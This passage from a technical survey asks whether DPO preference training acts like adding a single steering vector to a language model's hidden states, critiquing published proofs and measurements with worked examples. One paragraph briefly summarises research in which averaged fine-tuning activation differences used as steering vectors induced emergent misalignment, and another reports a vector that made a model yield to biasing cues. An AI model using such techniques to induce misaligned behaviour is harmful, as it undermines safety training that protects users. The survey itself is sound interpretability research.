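Their own approach adds a penalty on the squared distance between the current and original weights. With this penalty, their bound on how far the weights can move levels off instead of growing in proportion to training time. However, their bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation still keeps growing, and too strong a penalty makes the model learn the task less well. Their theorems also assume a squared loss, whereas DPO uses a logistic loss. DPO's β controls drift in the output probabilities,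 which is different from distance between weights.

Measurements suggest a weaker kind of stability. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps almost the same direction. The cosine similarity between the early and late kernels, treated as vectors, was above 0.99. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland also found that the relative influence of one training example on other inputs stays roughly stable.

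A cosine of 0.99 can miss the changes that matter most here. Suppose the kernel between two prompts starts as the matrix with rows (10, 9) and (9, 10) and ends with every entry equal to 10. The cosine between the two matrices is 0.999, but a training step affects the two prompts somewhat differently at the start and identically at the end. The cosine is high because it mostly reflects the large part that all prompts share, whereas whether a shift is constant across prompts depends on the differences between them.

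The stable kernel is therefore a reasonable approximation for short runs with small learning rates, but nobody has proved that it holds for DPO on a model of realistic size. "Stable" here means that the kernel doesn't change during training. It can still give every prompt a different shift, as the single-layer table shows.

### Is one training step the same as steering?

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) makes the much stronger claim, in Proposition 1, that one step of gradient descent on the preference loss with learning rate η is equivalent to steering with coefficient η. If that were right, every step of preference training would add the same vector to each prompt's hidden state at a given layer.

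The proof begins with a simplified loss, the average of −⟨h(x), v⟩ over the dataset, which Raina and colleagues also use. The simplification introduces little error near the start of training.

The proof goes wrong in the next line, which updates the hidden state at each layer by subtracting η times the loss gradient with respect to that hidden state. Gradient descent updates weights instead, and the resulting shift in the hidden state can be very different, even in the single linear layer. After a step on one example, the proof's rule moves that example's hidden state by ηv, but the true shift is η‖z₁‖²v. If z₁ is a normalised vector of 4,096 numbers with a root-mean-square size of 1, the true shift is 4,096 times as large. On any other prompt, the true shift is η⟨z₁, z⟩v, but the proof's rule gives no shift because the loss on the first example does not depend on another prompt's hidden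 state.

The proof then writes the gradient at each layer as an average over the whole dataset of the preference vectors, each carried back to that layer by the chain rule. But a prompt's hidden state enters only that prompt's own term of the loss, so the other prompts cannot contribute to its gradient. The average is the gradient with respect to something else, namely a single vector added to the hidden states of all prompts at that layer. So the averaging step assumes the shared vector that the proposition is supposed to establish. (A minus sign also goes missing, without affecting the conclusion.)

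The argument does prove that one gradient step on a set of trainable steering vectors, starting from zero, yields the averaged vectors. The same holds for a bias, a trainable vector b that some layers add to their output. If h = Wz + b, one DPO step changes b by ηβ Σ_i σ(−β·margin_i) v_i, which shifts h by the same amount for every input. The update to W adds another shift, which varies with z. In the two-example table, the averaged preference vector points along (2, 1), but the actual shift points in that direction for only one of the four inputs.

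Wolf and colleagues say the relation holds only "to a degree", and their main theorems concern only steering and do not depend on it. They leave fine-tuning to future work because, they argue, it makes many small changes that affect several behaviours, whereas steering takes one large step in one direction. Their theorem on alignment allows the shift in the final hidden state to vary with the prompt. A constant vector added at an early layer can produce such a shift, because the later layers process it differently on different prompts.

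### Matching the two inside a feed-forward block

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare the two kinds of change more carefully. They start with the gated feed-forward block used in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It multiplies its input h by two matrices, W_g and W_u, applies a nonlinear function φ to the first result, and multiplies the two results entry by entry (written ⊙) to get an inner vector m. A third matrix, W_d, maps m back to the size of the hidden state:

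output = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Now add a small vector Δh to the input, or make small changes to the three matrices instead. To first order, the output changes by

steering: W_d [ p ⊙ (W_g Δh) + q ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

fine-tuning: W_d [ p ⊙ (ΔW_g)h + q ⊙ (ΔW_u)h ] + (ΔW_d)m

where p = φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) and q = φ(W_g h). Adila and colleagues observe that the two expressions have the same form except for the extra term (ΔW_d)m, which comes from training the last matrix. They conclude that steering should act on the output of the block, where it can supply this term directly.

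The extra term in the fine-tuning expression does not prove that steering the input must fail. The steering expression is a square matrix times Δh, so wherever that matrix is invertible, some Δh reproduces the entire fine-tuning change. This Δh is different for every h, and a mismatch arises only when we restrict how the steering may depend on the input. A single fixed vector does not match the change even at the block's output, because every term in the fine-tuning expression contains h or m and therefore varies from prompt to prompt. Adila and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a "steering" update be a function of the hidden state, so their first-order equivalence is not evidence for a constant shift.

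They argue for intervening even later, after the block's output has been added to the running hidden state. A correction inside the feed-forward block cannot directly capture changes that fine-tuning made to attention. In a Llama 3.2 model on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns, the feed-forward output was 40–70% as large as the full hidden state after the block. They take this ratio as a limit on how much of the fine-tuning change a correction at the feed-forward output can cover, but it does not measure that change.

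### Functions that only one method can reach

Even at the best location, steering and fine-tuning can produce different functions. Proposition 4.1 in Adila and colleagues' paper considers a simplified block that maps x to x + W₂F(x), where F is a fixed nonlinear function. Fine-tuning W₂ changes only the second term. Steering, here a linear map applied to the block's output, must apply the same map to both terms.

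Their example uses ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The base model maps a number x to (x + ReLU(x), 0):

| | Formula | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (x + ReLU(x), 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Fine-tuned | (x + α₁ReLU(x), α₂ReLU(x)) | (−1, 0) | (1 + α₁, α₂) |
| Steered | (β₁(x + ReLU(x)), β₂(x + ReLU(x))) | (−β₁, −β₂) | (2β₁, 2β₂) |

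Fine-tuning can change the output at 1, but no choice of α₁ and α₂ changes the output at −1. Steering can change both, but only in the same proportion. Setting α₁ and α₂ to zero produces the function (x, 0), which steering cannot produce. Steering can also double every output, which is impossible with fine-tuning.

Training both together gives almost any linear combination of x and F(x). The proof of this part inverts the wrong matrix (it should invert I + δh, where δh is the steering map), but the result still holds once this is corrected. The restriction to a fixed F matters more than this error. As Adila and colleagues acknowledge, training the weights inside F could change what fine-tuning can produce, and fine-tuning a real model also trains its other layers.

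### What the accuracy figures measure

Adila and colleagues tested their method on six benchmarks covering commonsense reasoning, mathematics and one long-context task. Their adapter adds a low-rank linear function of the hidden state after every block. They compared it with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. They also tried replacing the adapter with one fixed vector per layer. The table gives the average gap to full fine-tuning, in percentage points:

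| Model | LoRA | Adapter | Fixed vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The adapter trains about 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and Adila and colleagues report that its performance is within 0.2–0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. They also claim in their abstract that the adapter consistently outperforms LoRA, but this is not true for Qwen3-4B.

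The fixed vectors are the closest test of a constant shift. They do surprisingly well on average, scoring only 1.7 points below full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, but they do much worse on some tasks. On ListOps, which asks for the result of nested operations on lists of numbers, Qwen3-4B scores 77.1% after full fine-tuning and 65.3% with fixed vectors. The main accuracy tables leave out the models' scores before training, so readers can't tell from them how much of the improvement the vectors recovered.

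Equal accuracy would not show that the hidden states moved in the same way either, since the researchers trained the adapters to get answers right, not to reproduce the shift that fine-tuning causes. Some direct evidence of overlap comes from training LoRA and an adapter together on Llama-3.2-1B, where the two produced strongly correlated shifts on 100 Winogrande prompts.

To get the extra functions implied by Proposition 4.1, they forced the two to write to perpendicular subspaces. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, this joint method beat every method used alone in three, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and tied with the best of them in two. These results are weak evidence that the proposition matters in practice.

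Adila and colleagues list several limits of their work. Their equivalence is local and first-order, so it may not hold when the changes are large. Their method steers at a new location and at every layer, and the experiments do not fully separate the effects of these two choices. They did not study side effects such as behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. One experiment used reinforcement learning and another used instruction data, but none used DPO.

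### Similar curves from different shifts

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts weight training and steering into one formula. The output of a linear layer with weight matrix W, bias b and input z becomes (W + sΔW)z + (b + sΔb), where s sets the strength of the change. Fine-tuning W and b shifts the output by s(ΔWz + Δb), LoRA shifts it by sΔWz with a low-rank ΔW, and a steering vector shifts it by sΔb, the only one of the three shifts that does not depend on z.

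Xu and colleagues nevertheless found that the methods behave alike as the strength s varies. They trained weight changes and steering vectors at one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT and one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, then measured the log-probability gap between answers that express a target concept and matched answers that express its opposite. For every method, the gap changed roughly linearly at small strengths and then levelled off. The models' ability to produce a coherent answer to the task peaked near zero strength and declined in both directions.

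These curves can't show whether the shift is constant or depends on the input. For any single prompt, sΔWz moves the layer's output along a straight line as s grows, just as sΔb does. With sΔWz, the direction of that line can vary between prompts and the curves can still look similar. Any smooth response also looks linear near s = 0. The results support treating strength as a common control for both methods, but they don't show that fine-tuning adds the same vector for every prompt.

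### The cost of replacing a weight update with its average

A weight update can still be turned into a steering vector, at a cost that Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, try to calculate. They multiply a LoRA update by a strength s and expand the hidden state around s = 0:

h(x, s) = h(x) + s·d(x) + remainder

The vector d(x) is the rate at which the hidden state changes as the weight update is gradually applied, and it depends on the prompt x. Averaging d(x) over a dataset gives a single steering vector, which is the best constant replacement for d(x) on that dataset in the least-squares sense.

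The approximation has two sources of error. The first is the remainder, which is at most proportional to s² and to the curvature of the hidden state as a function of s. The second is the spread of d(x) around its average. Kunda and colleagues bound the mean squared error from this spread by L²Q²/2, where L is the greatest distance between two inputs in the dataset and Q is the greatest rate at which d changes with the input. Wolf and colleagues leave this second error out of their proof. In the single-layer example, the shift is exactly linear in s, so the remainder is zero and all the error comes from averaging. The average of the four shifts in that table is (0.05, 0.05), which is shorter than any of them.

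Kunda and colleagues trained separate LoRA updates to make three small models answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic, sophisticated language. A classifier judged whether the outputs showed the intended style or combination of styles. Steering vectors derived from the updates succeeded 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for the best of five existing steering methods. Applying the weight updates themselves succeeded 78.2% of the time.

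The gap depended heavily on the behaviour. For bullet points, the derived vectors reached 63.5% and the weight updates 94.3%. For analogies, the figures were 20.2% and 74.2%, and on Gemma-4-E2B the vectors produced analogies only 0.5% of the time. A fixed vector could plausibly capture a formatting habit more easily than an analogy, which has to suit the question. But the weight updates also had an advantage because they acted at every layer, while the steering vectors acted at only one, so averaging may account for only part of the gap.

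Kunda and colleagues also tried combining the LoRA updates in a way that reduces both sources of error. This raised the vectors' average success on Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 55.4% to 64.7%, but on Gemma-4-E2B only from 31.8% to 32.0%.

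## When the shift is the same for every prompt, and when it is not

Replacing a weight update with its average shift is a good approximation if the shift hardly varies between prompts. Raina and colleagues claim that after DPO, the model's hidden state in the upper layers is approximately the base model's plus αv, with the same vector v for every prompt. Their gradient result does not imply this without further assumptions, which a preference dataset can easily violate.

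### From one pair of tokens to one global vector

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. For one pair of tokens, the log-probability gap is ⟨h(x), v⟩, where v is the preference vector.
2. The loss therefore pushes the final hidden state along +v.
3. All training pairs have roughly the same preference vector.
4. Updating the weights turns these pushes into a shift along v on every prompt, including prompts outside the training set.
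5. The shift keeps this direction over thousands of training steps, and its size is about the same for every prompt.

The proof establishes the linear gap and the push along v for single tokens and the final hidden state. The claims about weights and repeated steps depend on the kernel, which can change both the size and the direction of a shift. Even without considering the weights, the argument is incomplete, because the proof doesn't show that the preference vectors of different training pairs agree. For example, one pair of answers may first diverge at "Sorry" and "Sure", and another at "Paris" and "Lyon".

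To see how much this matters, suppose that all unembedding vectors have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. This is only a rough model of unrelated tokens, but it makes the cosines easy to calculate. If the first training pair prefers "Sorry" to "Sure", its preference vector compares with others like this:

| Second training pair | Cosine between the preference vectors |
|---|---|
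| "Sorry" preferred to "Here" | 0.5 |
| "Paris" preferred to "Lyon" | 0 |
| "Sure" preferred to "No" | −0.5 |
| "Sure" preferred to "Sorry" | −1 |

Raina and colleagues write that the gradient is proportional to −v "for any prompt x" and call the result a universal shift. This holds only while the two tokens stay fixed. They later say that the total update becomes low-rank if the preference vectors cluster around a few attributes such as helpfulness and honesty, but they assume this clustering in the data and do not measure it.

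Jafari and colleagues acknowledge in their September 2026 paper that the identity alone gives no common direction. They still write DPO's effect as αd⋆ with an approximately fixed d⋆, which they attribute to a local approximation by Raina and colleagues. A local approximation replaces a curve with a straight line over a short distance, so it cannot make different preference vectors point the same way. They are less careful in their appendix than in the main text. There they fix one pair of tokens, derive the gradient, and conclude that it points along the same vector for every prompt.

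### Conditions that make the shift constant

The kernel formula gives the shift on a prompt as a weighted sum of the training pairs' preference vectors, with more weight on pairs whose prompts are similar to that prompt. This sum is nearly the same for every prompt if the preference vectors cluster around one direction, the inputs to the trained layers share a large component, and the training steps are small enough for the formula to hold.

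The role of the common component is easiest to see in a single trainable layer. Write each input as z = m + r, where m is the same for all prompts and r is specific to the prompt and perpendicular to m. The similarity between a training input z_i and another input z is then

⟨z_i, z⟩ = ‖m‖² + ⟨r_i, r⟩

If the common component m is long compared with r, every pair of prompts has nearly the same similarity. Each prompt then receives nearly the same sum of preference vectors, so the shift can be constant even when those vectors point in many directions. Clustering still matters because scattered vectors partly cancel. If their sum is close to zero, the small differences in similarity determine each prompt's shift.

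Clustering without a common component gives a weaker result. If every pair has the same preference vector v but the similarities vary, the single layer shifts each prompt by α(x)v. The direction of the shift is fixed up to sign, but its size depends on the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that real hidden states have a large common component. Jafari and colleagues compared sentence-level hidden states from 2,550 steered responses. The similarity in position stayed high whether they grouped the responses by instruction, concept or genre, and it changed little when they shuffled the segments.

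### Two prompts with opposed preferences

In this illustration, which is not a published result, two training prompts have inputs of length 1. The common component accounts for 90% of each input's squared length, and the remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. Each prompt therefore has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other. The units are chosen so that a training step on one prompt shifts that prompt's own hidden state by v.

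If both prompts prefer the same token, each gets a shift of v from its own example and 0.9v from the other, so both have the same total shift of 1.9v.

Now suppose the second prompt has the opposite preference. This could easily happen in safety training, where "Sorry" should be preferred over "Sure" for a harmful request but not for a harmless one. The first prompt's shift is v − 0.9v = 0.1v, and the second's is 0.9v − v = −0.1v. Both shifts are in the right direction, but their average is zero, so the cosine between each shift and the mean is undefined. The matrix of the two shifts still has rank 1, as it does when the preferences agree.

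The model also learns more slowly when the preferences conflict. The margin on each prompt grows by 0.1‖v‖² per step, compared with 1.9‖v‖² when the preferences agree. While the margins are small, learning conflicting preferences therefore takes about 19 times as many steps as learning a shared one.

With more prompts, the common component can push some of them the wrong way. Suppose there are 100 training prompts, with the same similarities as before, and that v is preferred for 60 of them and −v for the other 40. After one step on the whole set, the 60 prompts have shifted by 18.1v and the other 40 by 17.9v. The shifts are all parallel and nearly equal, so measuring them at this point would give almost perfect support for the one-vector claim, even though the model has become worse on 40 prompts. Later steps would start to correct this, because the push weakens on pairs with a positive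 margin and strengthens on pairs with a negative one. How far the correction goes depends on the length of the run and the learning rate.

Researchers who build steering vectors use this kind of cancellation deliberately. Contrastive activation addition, a standard method, averages a model's hidden states over multiple-choice answers that show a behaviour and over answers that don't, then takes the difference between the two averages. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomises whether "A" or "B" marks the answer that shows the behaviour, so that the preference for one letter averages out and the difference due to the behaviour remains.

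### What a constant shift of the final hidden state cannot do

A constant shift at the last layer has a limitation that follows in two lines of algebra (again an illustration and not a published theorem). The log-odds of token a over token b at prompt x are ⟨h(x), e_a − e_b⟩. Add the same vector c to every final hidden state and leave the unembedding vectors alone. The new log-odds are

⟨h(x) + c, e_a − e_b⟩ = ⟨h(x), e_a − e_b⟩ + ⟨c, e_a − e_b⟩

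The added term does not depend on the prompt x, so for any two tokens a and b, the log-odds of a over b change by the same amount at every prompt. If they were higher at one prompt than at another before the shift, they still are afterwards.

Suppose a model's log-odds of starting with "Sorry" rather than "Sure" are −1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one. If it chooses only between these two tokens, it refuses with probability 0.27 on the harmful prompt and 0.5 on the harmless one. A constant shift of +2 in the log-odds raises these probabilities to 0.73 and 0.88. No constant shift can make the model refuse the harmful prompt more often than the harmless one.

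A constant shift only moves the threshold for refusing, but that may be enough if the base model is already more likely to refuse harmful prompts than harmless ones. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 0 on a harmful prompt and −3 on a harmless one. Adding 1.5 to both gives 1.5 and −1.5, so the model now usually refuses the harmful request and usually answers the harmless one.

The proof covers two individual tokens, but a refusal can begin with several different tokens. Suppose the model almost always begins its refusals with "Sorry" on one prompt and "Unfortunately" on another, and its total log-odds of refusing are −1 on the first and 0 on the second. A constant shift that adds 3 only to the logit of "Sorry" changes these to about 2 and 0, so the model becomes more likely to refuse the first prompt than the second. The proof also assumes that the shift is constant after the final normalisation.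 If the same vector is added before that step, the normalisation scales it differently on different prompts.

A shift with a fixed direction but a variable size can also reorder prompts. If α(x)d adds 3 to the log-odds on the harmful prompt and 0.5 on the harmless one, the log-odds become 2 and 0.5, and the model distinguishes the two prompts through α(x). Raina and colleagues give this formula, with d = v⋆, as the result of their spectral analysis and contrast it with a general linear map Δh(x) = Wh(x). However, a linear map of rank 1 has this same form. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies image-generating models, makes this point about rank-1 LoRA. It describes the update as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight, because the update adds a fixed direction b multiplied by aᵀz, where z is the input.

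### Why earlier layers escape the proof

A constant shift in an early layer can change which of two prompts the model is more likely to refuse, because later layers can process the shift differently on each prompt. Suppose one number u in an early hidden state is 1 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the harmless one, and the later layers compute the log-odds of refusal as −u + 4·ReLU(u − 2). Without the shift, the log-odds are −1 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the harmless one. Adding 2 to u on both prompts raises the log-odds to 1 on the harmful prompt and lowers them to −2 on the harmless one.

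This suggests that a constant vector should be more useful in the middle of a network than at its end, and experiments support this. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used bidirectional preference optimization (BiPO) to make a model more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. BiPO freezes the model's weights and uses a loss like DPO's to train one vector, which it adds to the hidden states of all input tokens at a chosen layer. During training it randomly adds or subtracts the vector, so the vector has to strengthen the behaviour when added and weaken it when subtracted. The vector worked best at intermediate layers. Raina and colleagues call DPO a "steering-vector optimizer", which is literally true of BiPO because it can train only a constant vector, a restriction that ordinary DPO doesn't have.

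Adding the average shift from fine-tuning to the base model can also reproduce much of a behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs the base and fine-tuned models on identical prompts, averages the differences in their activations at each layer, and uses the averages as steering vectors. These vectors induced emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that extends beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data.

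*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used a similar vector from supervised fine-tuning to study how often Llama-3.1-8B gives in to a biasing cue in the prompt. The base model gave in at a rate of 0.18. Adding the average shift at one early layer (12 or 14) raised the rate to 0.87–0.88, while a random vector of similar length had no effect. The researchers measured the shift on prompts without cues, so its effect generalised to prompts with them.

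The same experiment shows that the average shift depends on the prompts used to measure it. On generic prompts that were not multiple-choice questions, the average fine-tuning shift had a cosine of only about 0.7 with the original vector. Adding it to the base model increased how often the model gave in, but only to a rate of 0.28. Another vector, made by putting eight generic dialogue turns before the prompt, had a similar cosine with the original and raised the rate to between 0.53 and 0.62. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, but here it did not predict whether a vector would reproduce the behaviour.

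### The measurements behind the one-vector claim

Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH, keeping the token embeddings frozen. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the base model's final-layer hidden state from the trained model's, then averaged the differences to get a mean shift, v⋆. Most of the cosines between the individual prompts' shifts and v⋆ fell between 0.92 and 0.96.

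If 100 shifts pointed in unrelated random directions, each would have a cosine of about 0.1 with their mean, so averaging alone does not explain such high values. The shifts in this experiment pointed in similar but not identical directions. At a cosine of 0.94, the part of a shift perpendicular to the mean is still about a third as long as the whole shift. Cosines ignore length, so they can't show whether the shift was the same size on every prompt.

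The researchers also put the shifts into a matrix and computed its singular values. They report that the second was typically less than a tenth of the first, for both datasets and for two models, Llama-2-7B and one they call "Mistral-1.3B", and conclude that the update is effectively rank one. If all the shifts have the same length, cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 mean that 85–92% of the total squared length lies along the mean shift. A singular value ratio below 0.1 means that every other direction accounts for less than 1%, so the remaining 8–15% must be spread over at least nine more directions. By this estimate, the effective rank is 1 if the directions must account for 80% of the total squared length, but at least 5 if they must account for 95%.

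The first singular vector also pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean shift. Raina and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but it adds little, because the first singular vector of any set of vectors that lie close to their mean will point in nearly the same direction as that mean.

These measurements support a largely shared direction in the final layer. They do not show that the preferences caused it, because a large common component in the inputs could have the same effect. In the example with 100 prompts, suppose we assign the preferences v and −v by coin toss. The typical imbalance between the two groups is about 10 prompts, so the first step would shift every prompt by about 9v in the direction of the majority. The cosines would be almost 1 even though the labels were meaningless. Running DPO with randomly swapped labels would be a useful control. Other measurement choices,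 such as token position, can also inflate the apparent agreement.

The value of β may also have helped. Raina and colleagues used β = 1, ten times the value in the earlier examples. With β = 1, the push on a pair falls to about 1% of its initial strength by the time the margin reaches 5, compared with 76% when β = 0.1. A large β can therefore end training on each pair while the shift is small, when the first-order formula is most accurate.

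A more basic problem is that the paper uses v⋆ for different vectors. It is the mean shift in the section with the cosines, the "dataset-averaged preference vector" in the section on interventions, and e_w − e_l, the difference between two unembedding vectors, in the conclusion. The theory predicts a shift along preference vectors, while the cosines compare shifts with their own average. Connecting the two requires the cosine between the mean shift and the preference vectors, which the paper does not report. It does report that ⟨h(x), v⟩ rose after training on representative prompts, but successful training on a single-token pair must increase this quantity even if most of the shift is perpendicular to v.

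### Adding the vector and taking it away

Raina and colleagues also tested whether moving hidden states along these vectors changes behaviour. They added λv to the base model's hidden state, where v is a difference of unembedding vectors and λ is between −1 and 1. Increasing λ to moderate values improved alignment scores from an automatic evaluator and reduced toxicity. At higher values, the answers overlapped less with the reference answers and drifted from the original request.

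The reverse test subtracted λv⋆ from the DPO model's hidden state. Alignment scores fell steadily as λ increased, and near λ = 1 the model behaved almost like the base model.

How surprising this is depends on which vector they subtracted. If v⋆ is the mean shift, the result follows largely from the cosines. When all shifts have the same length and a cosine of 0.94 with their mean, subtracting the mean leaves about a third of each shift's length. The resulting hidden state is close to the base model's, so we would expect similar behaviour. If v⋆ is an average of unembedding differences, the result is much more surprising, because the theory does not imply that the vector's length matches the size of the learned shift.

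The effect of a fixed shift also depends on where it is added. Raina and colleagues define h(x) as the final hidden state. Adding a fixed vector c there adds ⟨c, e_y⟩ to the logit of every token y, which makes the same words more likely and the same words less likely at every position and on every prompt. This could plausibly reduce toxicity by suppressing offensive words, but it is hard to see how it could produce a policy of refusing some requests and answering others unless the base model already had most of that policy.

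Raina and colleagues say that alignment is typically restricted to the last few layers, citing a drop in spectral entropy (a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread) that begins around layer 22. They interpret the drop as a loss of diversity in the trained model's hidden states. A constant shift would not cause such a loss, since adding one vector to every hidden state leaves the distances between them unchanged. But it could lower the entropy if the researchers didn't first subtract the mean from the hidden states, because the added vector would enlarge one singular value. They don't state whether they did. *Alignment may be localized*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead reports that preference alignment in one language model is concentrated in a few circuits in the middle layers.

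### One vector from a hundred preference pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, tested how much a single vector can do without preference training. Their method, PaLRS, takes 100 preference pairs about mathematics or code. It feeds the model each answer without its question and records the hidden states at the template tokens that follow it. The difference between the averages for preferred and dispreferred answers is a candidate vector. They choose one candidate from a middle or late layer, rescale it to the length of the average hidden state for preferred answers, and add a multiple of it while the model generates.

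They tested five instruction-tuned models on small selections from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, maths vector | HumanEval, unsteered | HumanEval, code vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
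| Mistral-7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Every model improved on the target task. On five benchmarks of general ability, the average change was about 1% or less for most models, though Llama-3.2-3B lost about 3% with the maths vector. These results use the best configuration for each model, which the researchers found by grid search, so some of the gain may come from selection.

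PaLRS also beat DPO on every model, with an average relative gain of 10.4% on GSM8K, and took about a tenth of the time. But La Cava and Tagarelli trained DPO on the same 100 pairs, far fewer than DPO normally uses. The comparison shows that a steering vector works well with very little data, but not that it could replace a full DPO run.

These results are only indirect evidence about what DPO changes. The vector comes from an unmodified model processing two kinds of answer, and nobody compared it with the shift that DPO produces. The intervention is also large, since a coefficient of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the average hidden state. The useful range varied by model, and a coefficient of 1 was too strong for all of them. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B began to degrade at 0.4–0.6.

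The vectors may not be specific to the preferences they were derived from, either. On OLMo-2-7B, the code vector raised the GSM8K score to 0.78, slightly more than the maths vector did. On the two smallest Llama models, the code vector lowered the score by 8–10%.

La Cava and Tagarelli justify using a single vector by noting that the hidden states for preferred and dispreferred answers are mostly separated by small angles. They infer that the differences between these states point in a consistent direction, but this does not follow. If a preferred answer is at (10, 1) and its dispreferred partner is at (10, 0), the angle between them is small. Swapping the two positions leaves the angle unchanged but reverses the direction of the difference. Testing for consistency requires comparing the differences from separate pairs, as *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*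 (2025) does for contrastive activation addition in Llama-2-7B-chat. The more closely the differences agreed in direction, the better the resulting vector steered the model. Researchers therefore have to check this agreement for each dataset.

### Learning opposed preferences without moving the hidden state

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) analyses a task designed so that the preferred answer to some prompts is the rejected answer to others. The model reads a statement and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say something similar. To teach a persona such as agreeableness, DPO trains the model to prefer "Yes" for 500 statements that fit the persona and "No" for 500 that do not.

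Their theory trains only the unembedding matrix, which Raina and colleagues freeze. The hidden states therefore stay exactly where they were, and the activation shift is zero on every prompt. Yet the model can learn the task. At the first step, each fitting statement pushes the unembedding vector of "Yes" along its hidden state, and each unfitting statement pushes it the opposite way with equal strength. With equal numbers of both, the update is proportional to

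μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average hidden states of the fitting and unfitting statements. The vector of "No" moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

For example, let the averages be (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their difference is (0, 2), so the large shared component does not affect the update. The log-odds of "Yes" rise for the fitting statements and fall by the same amount for the unfitting ones, which a constant shift of the final hidden state could not achieve.

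Im and Li call the distance between the two averages preference distinguishability, here D. Their first theorem states that, with high probability and under conditions on the spread of the hidden states, the unembedding matrix moves by at most 6βηtD after t steps with learning rate η. They interpret this as showing that DPO learns behaviours faster when they are more distinguishable. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on how far the matrix moves, so it cannot prove that DPO learns any behaviour quickly.

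Their second theorem does give a lower bound. If the hidden states vary little within each group, the cosine between μ₊ − μ₋ and e_Yes − e_No, the vector that separates the statements the model accepts from those it rejects, grows at a guaranteed rate that increases with D. The guarantee is very weak. With the theorem's constants, the total guaranteed increase over the steps it covers is at most about 0.006 if the cosine starts at zero or above, and at most about 0.025 for any starting value. The increase in real training may be much larger.

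The third theorem, on accuracy, has a condition that no hidden state can satisfy. It guarantees the right answer for hidden states whose component along μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the averages, exceeds a threshold, but that threshold is greater than the maximum length the proof allows for a hidden state. An earlier inequality in the same proof is more useful. If e_Yes − e_No has a cosine of 0.9 with μ₊ − μ₋, the model classifies a hidden state correctly as long as its component along μ₊ − μ₋ is on the correct side and is at least 48% of its length.

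The exact calculation for the first step also shows why a model learning several behaviours at once initially learns some faster than others. The update is proportional to the average of the behaviours' individual differences. If one behaviour has the difference (4, 0) and another has (0, 1), the average is (2, 0.5). The initial improvement on each behaviour is proportional to the dot product of its own difference with this average, which is 8 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first behaviour is four times as distinguishable as the second, and the model initially learns it sixteen times as fast.

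Im and Li's experiments are better evidence for the general pattern than the bounds are. The loss fell faster for more distinguishable behaviours, both when they trained only Llama-2-7B's unembedding layer and when they trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. When they trained two behaviours together, the one with the larger predicted advantage improved faster.

Full training also moved the hidden states, by a vector that varied between statements. After DPO, the final hidden states of fitting and unfitting statements were generally further apart, and each group was more concentrated relative to the distance between them. A constant shift would have changed neither the distance nor the concentration. Raina and colleagues found nearly parallel shifts in the same model, Llama-2-7B, so whether DPO shifts a model's hidden states uniformly can depend on the preferences in the training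 data.

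## How many directions the measured shift occupies

Raina and colleagues reported that shifts measured on many prompts lie nearly along a single direction, as they would if one vector described the shift on every prompt. But the number of directions depends on how much of the variation the count must cover, whether both models receive the same formatting, and, most of all, whether researchers subtract the average shift before counting.

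### Before and after subtracting the mean

To count directions, researchers place the activation shifts from n prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix:

M = [Δh(x₁), Δh(x₂), …, Δh(x_n)]

The effective rank at 95% is the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the total squared length of these shifts. If m is the mean shift, that total splits into two parts:

Σ ‖Δh(x_i)‖² = n‖m‖² + Σ ‖Δh(x_i) − m‖²

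The direction of the mean shift m always accounts for at least n‖m‖² of the total squared length of the n shifts. If that is at least 95% of the total, the effective rank is 1, no matter how the shifts differ from one another.

Here is a small example with two harmful and two harmless prompts:

| Prompt | Shift | Shift minus the mean |
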